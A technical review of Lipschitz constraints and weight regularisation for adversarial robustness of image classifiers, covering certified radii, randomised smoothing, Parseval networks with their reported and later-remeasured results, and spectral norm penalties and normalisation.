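# Lipschitz constraints and weight regularisation for adversarial robustness of neural networks

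## How a Lipschitz bound limits an attacker

A neural network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that the network's output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Since 2013, researchers have tried to use this constant to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. When L is small, a small change to the input can cause only a small change in the output, so a prediction should stay the same if its score is well above those of the other classes.

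Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which take in an image as a list of pixel values, compute a score for each class, and predict the class with the highest score. A common test dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so the network receives 3,072 numbers.

### Measuring a perturbation

The size of a perturbation is commonly measured in two ways. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single value, however many values change. A threat model specifies the measure and the budget, which is the largest perturbation the attacker may use.

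The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ measures permit different attacks. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141. An attacker can use all of it to change one value by 36 of the 255 brightness levels, or spread it over all 3,072 values in the image, changing each by about 0.65 of a level. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by eight levels at once, for an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. A robustness figure therefore means little without its measure and budget.

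### Accuracy under attack and accuracy with a proof

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. A stronger attack may lower this figure, as has often happened. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that many defences in papers accepted at a leading conference in 2018 proved inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced.

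A certified radius is a distance within which a proof rules out any perturbation that changes the prediction. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. If the proof and its implementation are sound, CRA is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, so no future attack within the threat model can push accuracy below it. CRA may underestimate the true robust accuracy, since an input can be safe without a proof.

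*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) reports a network that classified 72.16% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy was 64.12% under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping the total change within the budget. Its CRA at radius 36/255 was 58.26%. Li and colleagues do not restate the radius beside the attack results, but if it was the same, the true robust accuracy was between 58.26% and 64.12%. Training on artificially generated images has since raised CRA by up to eight points in some cases, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the field by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026).

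### The two main alternatives

Adversarial training is the standard empirical defence. During training, an attack searches for the worst perturbation of each training image within the budget, and the network learns from the perturbed image in place of the original. Because the search is approximate, training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and does not guarantee robustness. It works well against known attacks. Brau and colleagues put the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for a model trained on 300 million generated images, but they give no measure or budget with the figure, so it cannot be compared with a CRA. Adversarial training is also related to Lipschitz bounds. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved that one form of PGD-based adversarial training is equivalent to penalising how strongly the network stretches perturbations around the training data.

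Randomised smoothing does give a guarantee, of a statistical kind. It takes any classifier, runs it on many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, and returns the class that wins the vote. The clearer the vote, the larger the certified ℓ2 radius, which is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two leading classes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The noise in effect imposes a Lipschitz constant from outside: after the transformation Φ⁻¹, each smoothed score is 1/σ-Lipschitz whatever the underlying classifier does. The probabilities come from sampling, however, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and every prediction costs many runs of the network. In 2019 Li and colleagues claimed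 the best results only among deterministic methods, because smoothing already certified much more. The attraction of a Lipschitz bound is a certificate without sampling, from one run of the network.

### Bounding a network through its layers

Most of a network consists of linear layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix W of learned weights and adds a fixed vector. The fixed vector cancels when two outputs are subtracted, so only W affects the distance between them. In two dimensions, the vectors of length 1 form a circle, which W turns into an ellipse. The half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches or shrinks vectors along particular perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is called the spectral norm, and it is the layer's Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance. A convolution, which slides a small filter across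 an image, is also linear and corresponds to a very large matrix.

Activation functions sit between the linear layers. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

Bounding the whole network is then a matter of following a perturbation through it. If the first layer can stretch a change by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together can stretch it by at most L₁ · L₂. Repeating the step for K layers gives

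Lip(F) ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K.

The rule holds in any p-norm, such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞, as long as every layer is measured in the same norm. Its drawback, as Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) point out in *Parseval Networks*, is that the constant can grow exponentially with depth. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024. The standard attention layers in language models have no finite constant, which is one reason work on certificates has stayed mostly with convolutional networks.

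*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", described how imperceptible changes fool image classifiers and looked for an explanation in the layers' norms. For AlexNet, an influential image classifier of the time, it reported upper bounds between 2.75 and 11 on the Lipschitz constants of individual layers. Their product, leaving out the normalisation layers, is about 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large upper bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, since the true constant may be far lower, but a small one would rule them out within some distance. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, and much of the later work builds on that suggestion.

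### Why the product can be far too large

Take two layers in two dimensions, with weight matrices

W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 2).

The first layer, W₁, doubles the horizontal coordinate and halves the vertical one, and the second, W₂, does the opposite. Both have spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But W₂W₁ is the identity matrix, so the true constant is 1, and it is still 1 with a ReLU between the layers. The bound is loose because it has to cover the case where both layers stretch the same direction most, and here those directions are at right angles.

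*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) showed that the product bound is generally loose. It is exact only if each activation layer maps the most-stretched output direction of one matrix onto the input direction that the next matrix stretches most. In practice these directions tend to misalign. In an idealised case, where the directions are random and each matrix stretches along essentially one of them, each activation layer shrinks the true constant by a factor of about π relative to the bound. For five linear layers with four activation layers between them, the bound is then nearly 100 times the true constant.

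Scaman and Virmaux also trained small networks on a two-dimensional problem, where a grid search over the inputs comes close to the true Lipschitz constant. With four layers, the product bound was 33 and the grid search found 6.6. With ten layers, the bound was 19,248 and the grid search found 17.1, a more than thousandfold difference. For AlexNet, with different weights from those Szegedy and colleagues had used, the product bound was 36 million, and it was not known how far this exceeded the true constant. They proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. Their refined estimate for AlexNet was about six times smaller than the product bound, but still in the millions.

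A defender can shrink the matrices until the bound is acceptable, but because the bound is loose, the network loses expressive power. Halving both matrices in the example lowers the product bound to the desired 1, but the two layers together then multiply everything by 0.25, which is a quarter of the sensitivity that the bound would allow.

Orthogonal layers avoid this slack. All the singular values of an orthogonal matrix equal 1, so it rotates or reflects the space without stretching any direction, and there is no most-stretched direction to misalign. The product of two orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 is exact at any depth. Two other sources of loss remain. A matrix with more inputs than outputs must discard some directions, even if its rows are orthonormal, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their proof for rectangular matrices in *Lipschitz Continuity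 in Deep Learning*. ReLU also sets negative values to zero. These losses affect training too, because a gradient passing back through layers with constant at most 1 can shrink at each layer, and no layer can enlarge it again. Li and colleagues therefore wanted every layer, including activations, to have gradient norm preservation, which means that the layer does not shrink the gradients passed back through it.

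### From the bound to a certified radius

A known L turns into a guarantee by way of the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation of ℓ2 length r. The list of scores, taken as one vector, can then move by at most L · r. The attacker wants the leading score to fall, say by a, and a rival score to rise, say by b. Since a and b are two coordinates of a single movement,

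a² + b² ≤ (L · r)².

The gap between the two classes closes by a + b. For a given value of a² + b² that sum is largest when a and b are equal, and then it is √2 · L · r. As long as √2 · L · r is smaller than the margin, the rival cannot catch up. No other class can either, because each of them started at least as far behind. Solving for r gives the certificate:

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

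Tsuzuku and colleagues give the full proof. Certifying the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255 requires a margin of √2 × 0.141, or about 0.2, at L = 1 and a margin of about 2 at L = 10. The calculation uses only the network's output scores and a constant that stays fixed after training. A loose bound shrinks the certified radius, because the defender has to divide the margin by the constant he can prove rather than the true one. If a classifier's bound were as loose as that of the ten-layer network above, every certified radius would be more than a thousand times smaller.

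The certificate also has an ℓ∞ version, in which 2 replaces √2 and L is the Lipschitz constant with respect to ℓ∞ distance. An ℓ2 certificate can be converted into an ℓ∞ one, but the radius becomes much smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, so changing each by the same amount moves the image an ℓ2 distance of √3072 ≈ 55 times that amount. A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.141 therefore protects against ℓ∞ changes of only about 0.65 of a brightness level on the 0–255 scale.

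### Small constants and useful margins

The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L, so a smaller L does not by itself make a network more robust. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 reduces L by a factor of 1,000, but it reduces every margin by the same factor, so the certified radii do not change. A large margin also guarantees little if L is large or unknown.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a large margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network, whose constant is guaranteed to be at most 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24, although by the formula its margin was only about 0.34.

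Training therefore has to produce margins that are large relative to L. In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues did this by adding √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class during training, where c is the radius they wanted, so the correct class had to lead by at least that much for the network to count as right. In a small network without this training, their upper bound on L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, and the median certified radius was 0.012. With it, the bound was only about 1.4 times the steepest slope, and the median radius was 1.02. For comparison, an attack fooled the ordinary network with a median perturbation of 0.97. The training reduced both the constant and the looseness of the bound, which suggests that the looseness depends a good deal on how the network is trained, and not just on the product bound itself. Later losses, such as GloRo, encourage large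 margins relative to L in other ways.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also note a limit to training for a larger radius. If c is extremely large, the best solution is a network that ignores its input. Such a network gives every image the same scores, so its Lipschitz constant is 0 and no perturbation can change its prediction. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common in the test set, its CRA would be 10% at every radius, because it would be right about one class and wrong about the other nine. A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so CRA counts only certified inputs that the network also classifies correctly. One can check correctness on a labelled test set, but not on a new image in use.

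### Three places to impose the bound

Brau and colleagues classify the methods by where they control L. One option is to add a penalty to the loss, which encourages a property of the weights without guaranteeing it. Parseval networks, introduced in 2017, use this approach to keep weight matrices close to tight frames, the rectangular counterparts of orthogonal matrices. A penalty is easy to add to an existing network, but it competes with the classification loss, so anyone who wants a certificate must still bound the Lipschitz constant of the trained network. The usual tool, power iteration, approaches a spectral norm from below, so it can underestimate the norm and overstate the certified radius.

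The constraint can also be built into the form of the layer. The optimiser adjusts free parameters, and a fixed formula turns them into weights that satisfy the constraint whatever the parameters are. The simplest formula divides a matrix by its spectral norm. Another takes any square matrix θ, subtracts its transpose and applies the matrix exponential, which always gives an orthogonal matrix. The constraint then holds throughout training, apart from approximation and rounding errors, but every training step has to compute the formula in every layer and backpropagate through it.

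The last place to enforce orthogonality is the optimiser's update. The layers are ordinary, and their weight matrices start out orthogonal. A normal gradient step would take a matrix off the set of orthogonal matrices, so the optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set, then moves along the set's curved surface instead of in a straight line. Training therefore doesn't need the conversion formula. The method works only for plain matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no such update that acts directly on the filters of a convolution, so networks of this type have to mix neighbouring pixels in some other way.

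## Parseval networks: weight matrices kept close to tight frames

Szegedy and colleagues suggested a layer-by-layer penalty in 2013 but gave no algorithm for it. A team at Facebook AI Research published one in 2017, in *Parseval Networks*. The method moves each hidden layer's weight matrix towards a Parseval tight frame, which has spectral norm 1, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays small in a deep network. It also replaces the sums in residual networks with weighted averages.

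Parseval networks limit their Lipschitz constant L because it bounds how much a perturbation can raise the loss. With the usual classification loss, an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can raise the loss on any image by at most √2 · L · ε. At L = 1 and the common CIFAR-10 radius of 0.141, the increase is at most 0.2.

### Frames and tight frames

A frame is a set of vectors f₁, …, f_n that between them reach every direction in a space. More precisely, there must be two positive numbers A and B such that every vector x in the space satisfies

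A‖x‖² ≤ ⟨x, f₁⟩² + … + ⟨x, f_n⟩² ≤ B‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x and ⟨x, f⟩ is its inner product with f. A frame can contain more vectors than the space has dimensions, so unlike a basis it may be redundant. In a tight frame, A equals B. In a Parseval tight frame both equal 1, so the inner products, taken together as a vector, have exactly the same Euclidean length as x.

Three vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart and each of length √(2/3), form a Parseval tight frame. Written as the columns of a matrix W, they give the two rows

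√(2/3) · (1, −1/2, −1/2) and √(2/3) · (0, √3/2, −√3/2).

Both rows of W have length 1 and are perpendicular, so WWᵀ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The product in the other order, WᵀW, is a 3 × 3 matrix with 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 everywhere else. It cannot be the identity, because W has only two rows and WᵀW therefore has rank at most 2.

For a wide matrix, meaning one with more inputs than outputs, the condition is therefore WWᵀ = I. *Parseval Networks* requires a wide matrix to have orthonormal rows, but gives the condition as WᵀW ≈ I, with an identity matrix whose size fits only WWᵀ. For a tall matrix the condition is WᵀW = I, and for a square one the two conditions are equivalent. In every case, all the singular values equal 1, and so does the spectral norm. The wide matrix in the example still maps the input (1, 1, 1) to zero.

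The rows must be perpendicular to one another as well as having length 1. A matrix with 100 identical rows of length 1 has a spectral norm of 10, because an input along the shared direction produces the same response 100 times. Cisse and colleagues therefore distinguish their method from weight normalisation, an earlier technique that controls only the length of each row.

### The penalty and its effect on a singular value

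The penalty on each weight matrix is

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries and β sets the strength. For a wide matrix this penalty can never reach zero, but the error in the notation does no harm in practice. Replacing WᵀW with WWᵀ changes the penalty only by a constant, so both versions have the same gradient. A small step against that gradient gives the update

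W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

(The exact gradient has an extra factor of 2, which the paper drops. This only changes the scale of β.)

Training alternates between an ordinary gradient step on the classification loss and one such update. Cisse and colleagues considered two stricter options. They judged optimisers that keep the weights exactly on the set of orthogonal matrices too slow for neural networks. Repeating the update until the matrix became orthonormal would also take a lot of computation, and it might move the weights far from where the gradient step had just put them.

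The update leaves the singular directions of W alone and changes each singular value σ separately:

σ → (1 + β)σ − βσ³.

A singular value of exactly 1 does not change. With β = 0.5, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.6875, then about 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999 over four updates. Brau and colleagues point out that this choice of β gives the first-order Björck–Bowie step, a classical procedure for turning a matrix into an orthogonal one. Near 1, each step roughly squares the remaining error. A singular value of 2.5, however, would become about −4.1 and then diverge, so users first rescale the matrix until its spectral norm is at most 1. A singular value of 0 stays at 0 for any β.

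The 2017 experiments on CIFAR images used β = 0.0003. At that strength, one update reduces a singular value of 2 to 1.9982. If gradients from the loss did not oppose this shrinkage, the value would reach 1.1 after about 2,400 updates and 1.01 after about 6,100. Training on CIFAR-10 was long enough for this, since it ran for 200 passes through the data at about 390 updates each, and 6,100 updates take about 16 passes.

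The larger problem is that the classification loss may counteract the penalty. At σ = 1.1, the penalty lowers σ by only 0.00007 per update, so a loss that raised it by the same amount would hold it there. In a plain chain of 28 layers, a Lipschitz constant of 1.1 per layer gives a bound of about 14 for the whole network. Over the CIFAR runs, the balance shifted towards the penalty, because the learning rate, which scales the steps on the loss, fell from 0.1 to 0.0008 while the penalty's step size stayed the same.

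Cisse and colleagues plotted the singular values of two layers in a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. With the Parseval update, the values clustered tightly around 1. Ordinary training spread them widely, and weight decay, a standard penalty on the size of the weights, drove many close to 0. The researchers describe the plots for convolutional networks as similar. The plots show that the update largely works as intended, but the Lipschitz bound depends on the largest singular value in each layer, which the researchers do not report.

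### Sampled rows, convolutions and residual sums

The update multiplies large matrices together, which is slow in wide, fully connected layers. To save time, the algorithm can update only a random subset of the rows. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of rows, so a sample of 30%, which Cisse and colleagues found to work well in layers of 2,048 units, needs about 9% as much as the full update. Each update makes the sampled rows more nearly perpendicular to one another. Any given pair of rows is sampled together in only about one update in eleven, but over many updates every pair is included.

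A convolution can lengthen a perturbation even when its weight matrix W does not. A one-dimensional convolution whose filter covers 2k + 1 neighbouring positions is equivalent to copying each neighbourhood into a column and multiplying the column by W. Each input value appears in up to 2k + 1 neighbourhoods, so the copying can lengthen a perturbation by a factor of √(2k + 1). Parseval networks correct for this by multiplying the output by (2k + 1)^(−1/2), which is about 0.58 for a filter of width three.

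The paper derives only the one-dimensional case. On an image, a 3 × 3 filter copies each pixel up to nine times, so by the same reasoning the factor would be 1/3. This factor is safe but can be smaller than necessary. For example, a filter that passes the central pixel through unchanged already has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the rescaling would reduce it to 1/3. Later methods avoid this by computing the norm of the convolution itself.

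The last change concerns residual networks (ResNets), whose blocks add their input to their output. If both terms have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2. The 28-layer ResNet type used in the experiments contains twelve such sums, which gives a bound of 2¹² = 4,096 even with orthonormal weights. Parseval networks replace each sum with a convex combination, a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the constant is at most 1. The network learns these weights. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves them to the nearest permitted values, so 0.8 and 0.5, for example, become 0.65 and 0.35.

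### The 2017 experiments

In their main tests, Cisse and colleagues used wide ResNets, which have more channels and fewer layers than the original ResNets. They trained them on CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 classes; and SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. The ordinary networks were trained with weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout, which switches off random units during training. For the Parseval networks, β was 0.0003 on the two CIFAR datasets and 0.0001 on SVHN, chosen because these values did best on held-out images.

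The attack was the fast gradient sign method. It computes once how the loss depends on each pixel value, then changes every value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. The paper measures the strength of the attack by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖) for an image x and a perturbation δ. A lower SNR means a stronger attack. The perturbation is 0.3% as long as the image vector at an SNR of 50, 1% at 40, and 2.2% at 33. According to the paper, people can see the perturbation at an SNR of 30.

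The table gives the accuracies in per cent. "Orthogonality only" means that the network used the Parseval update but kept ordinary residual sums.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | SNR 50 | SNR 40 | SNR 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.63 | 90.16 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| | Orthogonality only | 95.82 | 91.85 | 78.79 | 61.38 |
| | Full Parseval | 96.28 | 93.03 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Ordinary | 95.49 | 91.17 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
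| | Orthogonality only | 95.59 | 92.31 | 87.02 | 85.23 |
| | Full Parseval | 96.08 | 92.51 | 86.89 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 79.70 | 65.76 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| | Orthogonality only | 81.07 | 70.33 | 49.97 | 32.99 |
| | Full Parseval | 80.72 | 72.43 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | Ordinary | 79.23 | 67.06 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| | Orthogonality only | 80.34 | 69.27 | 53.21 | 52.60 |
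| | Full Parseval | 80.19 | 73.41 | 58.86 | 39.56 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 98.38 | 97.04 | 92.71 | 88.11 |
| | Orthogonality only | 97.91 | 97.55 | 93.73 | 89.09 |
| | Full Parseval | 98.13 | 97.86 | 93.55 | 88.47 |

Without adversarial training, the full method beat the ordinary network at every attack strength on all three datasets. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 at an SNR of 40, where accuracy rose from 44.62% to 55.41%. On SVHN the gains were about one point or less.

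Only about half of that largest gain came from the tight frames. Orthogonality alone raised accuracy to 49.97%, and the weighted averages supplied the rest. Under the strongest attack, orthogonality alone lowered accuracy on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 67.21% to 61.38%, and adding the weighted averages raised it to 69.10%.

Adversarial training helped far more than Parseval training against strong perturbations. Cisse and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with images perturbed by a one-step attack. At an SNR of 33 on CIFAR-10, this raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 67.21% to 84.87%, while the full Parseval method without adversarial training reached 69.10%. Against the weakest attack, Parseval training did better, with 93.03% compared with 91.17% for adversarial training. They concluded that Parseval training protects against small perturbations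 and adversarial training helps against larger ones, and they recommended combining the two against strong attacks. The CIFAR-100 results contradict this recommendation. At an SNR of 33, adding the full Parseval method to adversarial training cut accuracy from 51.78% to 39.56%, below the 41.19% for Parseval training alone.

On clean images, the full method gained 0.65 points on CIFAR-10 and about one point on CIFAR-100. The paper claims a gain on every dataset, but its table shows the ordinary network ahead on SVHN, by 98.38% to 98.13%. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

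The paper also reports two benefits unrelated to attacks. Parseval networks learned faster than ordinary ones, with little extra computation per step in the convolutional networks, and they used more of their capacity. In the fourth layer of a fully connected network trained the ordinary way with weight decay, 99% of the variation in the activations lay in about 0.5% of the dimensions, which is roughly ten out of 2,048, or one per class. With Parseval training, the same share of the variation took up 56% of the dimensions.

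### Gaps between the bound and the tests

The update limits how far the network can stretch an ℓ2 perturbation, but the gradient sign method is designed for ℓ∞. Cisse and colleagues describe an ℓ∞ version of their constraint, which rescales each row so that the absolute values of its entries sum to no more than 1, but they did not test it. The SNR is also based on ℓ2 length, and an attacker limited by ℓ2 length would do better to concentrate the changes on the most sensitive pixels than to spread them evenly.

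A single gradient step is also a weak attack under any measure, because it follows the slope of the loss at the original image and can miss stronger adversarial examples if the slope changes along the way. The paper defends the choice by arguing that examples made this way often transfer between networks, so they represent an attacker who does not know the network. It mentions an iterative version of the attack but reports no results for it.

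The paper does not certify any prediction. The Parseval update applies only to hidden layers, and ordinary weight decay controls the last layer. Even if every hidden layer had a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, the bound for the whole network would be the spectral norm of the last layer, which the paper does not report.

Batch normalisation raises a more basic problem because it can enlarge perturbations even when the weight matrices are constrained. During training, the layer divides each channel by its standard deviation over the current batch and multiplies the result by a learned factor. After training, it multiplies each channel by a fixed number that may be well above 1. For example, a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a learned factor of 1 has its perturbations enlarged tenfold. If the layer comes directly after a convolution, it also cancels the (2k + 1)^(−1/2) rescaling.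 The paper lists batch normalisation among the settings of the ordinary networks and does not say whether the Parseval networks kept it. If they did, the bound of 1 per layer does not hold.

### Later measurements

The 2017 claims still circulate. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists Parseval networks among the defences for image classifiers and relays a claim that a rival training method called "deep defense" did better, but it includes no new tests of either. Another group produced more informative measurements by training Parseval networks itself to compare with its own defence.

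Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018) describe that defence in *Laplacian Networks*. It links similar training images in a graph at each layer and penalises abrupt changes in the similarity between images of different classes from one layer to the next. For the comparison, they trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with the Parseval penalty strength β set to 0.01, about 33 times the 2017 value, and updated every row. They also fixed the weights in the residual averages at 0.5 instead of learning them.

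Lassance and colleagues kept batch normalisation before every convolution except the first, so their Parseval networks had no valid Lipschitz bound either. They may also have rescaled the convolutions too weakly. They give the divisor as √(2k + 1), where k is the kernel size. If taken literally, that is about 2.65 for a 3 × 3 filter, but the copying argument calls for 3. They therefore measured the effect of the penalty on an otherwise ordinary network.

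Rosar Kos Lassance (2020) attacked such networks with PGD in his doctoral thesis, *Graphs for deep learning representations*. The attack took 20 steps and could change each value by up to 0.01, which corresponds to an SNR of about 33. Median accuracy was 1.18% for ordinary networks and 1.72% for Parseval networks. The group's own method reached 5.2%, or 5.6% when combined with Parseval training. All four figures are below the 10% expected from random guessing. The 2017 paper had reported 69.10% for its full method against a one-step attack of about the same strength. The networks differ, so the gap is not due to the attacks alone, but it shows that accuracy against a one-step attack is a poor guide to accuracy against an attack with more steps.

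Some of the benefit remains when the attack changes. Rosar Kos Lassance also tested networks on perturbations that one-step attacks produced for other networks, which rules out the possibility that a network only hides its gradients from the attacker. On perturbations made for a network with the group's own regulariser, an ordinary network had 61.49% accuracy and a Parseval network had 68.21%. On perturbations made for a network trained by both methods, the figures were 72.51% and 73.87%, respectively. These results come from one selected network per method.

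In the thesis, Rosar Kos Lassance also added random noise to 1,000 training images and measured how steeply the outputs changed. Parseval networks were less steep than ordinary ones at large distances from the images, but their slope rose quickly close to them. This casts doubt on the idea that Parseval training mainly protects the area immediately around each image. Random noise rarely points in the steepest direction, so these measurements underestimate the slopes an attacker could find.

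Tests with everyday corruptions, such as blur, fog and image compression, suggest that Parseval training improves overall accuracy but not resistance to corruption. Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019) tested the group's existing networks in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*. Parseval training lowered the error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 11.9% to 10.2%, and on corrupted images from 31.6% to 30.5%. Corruption added 20.3 points of error to the Parseval networks and 19.7 to the ordinary ones. Another group's network, with an ℓ2 constraint built into its structure, had a clean error of 20.9%, but corruption added only 7.6 points. The comparison is rough because the architecture was different, but it suggests that a strict constraint gives more stability and less accuracy than the penalty does.

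Lassance and colleagues argue that the original method does not strictly enforce its bound, since it disregards batch normalisation and uses a very small β. As further evidence, they note that it does not stop the training loss from falling to zero. Some images of different classes lie close together, so the output of a network that separates them completely must change sharply between them. Zero training loss is therefore good evidence that the network as a whole has a large Lipschitz constant, but weaker evidence about the hidden layers, because the unconstrained last layer could produce the sharp change by itself.

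The improvement in clean accuracy also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, Rosar Kos Lassance found a gain from 78.7% to 80.1%, close to the gain reported in 2017. Under a one-step attack at an SNR of 33, accuracy rose only from 20.5% to 22.0%, whereas the 2017 paper had reported a rise of almost seven points. On ImageNet32x32, a reduced version of ImageNet, the penalty lowered clean accuracy from 52.1% to 48.1% and accuracy under Gaussian noise from 36.8% to 34.1%. He attributes these drops to difficulty tuning β. The 2019 comparison had already omitted Parseval networks on this dataset because the group could not find settings that gave good clean accuracy.

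## Spectral norm penalties, norm caps and later orthogonality penalties

The Parseval penalty pulls every singular value of a weight matrix towards 1. A Lipschitz bound depends only on the largest singular value, the spectral norm, so a method can leave the smaller ones unconstrained. From 2017 onwards, researchers published several methods that act on the spectral norm, as well as new penalties that aim for orthogonality but measure it differently.

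A 3 × 3 matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.1 shows how these methods differ. As a layer, it triples a perturbation in one direction, preserves its size in another and shrinks it tenfold in the third. Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. That sum equals the sum of the squared singular values, so each step of weight decay multiplies every singular value by the same factor, slightly below 1. When the largest has fallen from 3 to 1, the other two have fallen to 0.33 and 0.033, and the layer passes on almost nothing in its weakest direction.

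### Penalising the largest singular value

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, proposed a penalty on the spectral norms alone:

(λ/2) · (σ(W₁)² + … + σ(W_K)²),

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix W. The gradient of one term is λ · σ₁ · u₁v₁ᵀ. Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, v₁ is the input direction that the matrix stretches most, and u₁ is the output direction that v₁ turns into. A step against this gradient lowers σ₁ and leaves the other singular values unchanged.

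With the paper's λ of 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, each update lowers the example's largest singular value, 3, by 0.1%. Without the classification loss, it would reach 1 after about 1,100 updates, and the singular values would be 1, 1 and 0.1. The two equal values would then fall together, because each update lowers whichever is larger. The penalty always pushes the norm towards zero, so the final norm depends on how strongly the classification loss opposes this.

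In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) object that the penalty adds the layers' squared norms, whereas the Lipschitz bound multiplies their norms. For example, two layers with norms of 4 and 0.25 have a bound of 1, while two layers with norms of 2 have a bound of 4, yet the penalty is about twice as large for the first pair.

### Power iteration

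Computing all the singular values of a large matrix at every training step would take too long. Yoshida and Miyato estimate the largest one by power iteration, which needs only multiplications of a matrix by a vector:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv and rescale it to length 1. The result is u.
3. Compute Wᵀu and rescale it to length 1. The result is the new v.
4. Take the length of Wv as the estimate of the spectral norm, or repeat from step 2 for a better one.

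Each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. In the example the factors are 9, 1 and 0.01, so v quickly turns towards the direction the matrix stretches most. If v starts with equal components along all three directions, the estimate is 1.83 before the first round, 2.98 after it and 2.9998 after the second.

The estimate is never too high, because the spectral norm is the greatest length that Wv can have when v has length 1. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close together. If they were 3 and 2.9, the estimate would still be 2.98 after ten rounds. A spectral norm penalty tends to bring the two values close together, since it pushes the largest down to the next.

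Weights change little between training steps, so the algorithm reuses v from the previous step and runs only one more round, which Yoshida and Miyato found sufficient. Each round takes two matrix-vector products. Passing a batch of 64 inputs forwards and backwards through the same fully connected layer takes the equivalent of about 192, so the round adds about 1% to the layer's computation.

### Dividing by the spectral norm

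Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaced the penalty with a division. The optimiser still updates an ordinary matrix W, but the network uses

W / σ(W),

which has a spectral norm of 1 if the estimate of σ(W) is exact. The example becomes 1, 0.33 and 0.033 in one step. These are the values that weight decay reaches when it brings the 3 down to 1, but the division keeps the largest value at 1 and weight decay would go on shrinking it.

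Training also differentiates through the division. Multiplying W by a constant does not change W / σ(W), so the optimiser can only change the singular values relative to one another. Miyato and colleagues show that the gradient contains an extra term along u₁v₁ᵀ, whose strength depends on the current data. They interpret this term as an adaptive penalty that stops a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction. Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, by contrast, does not depend on the data.

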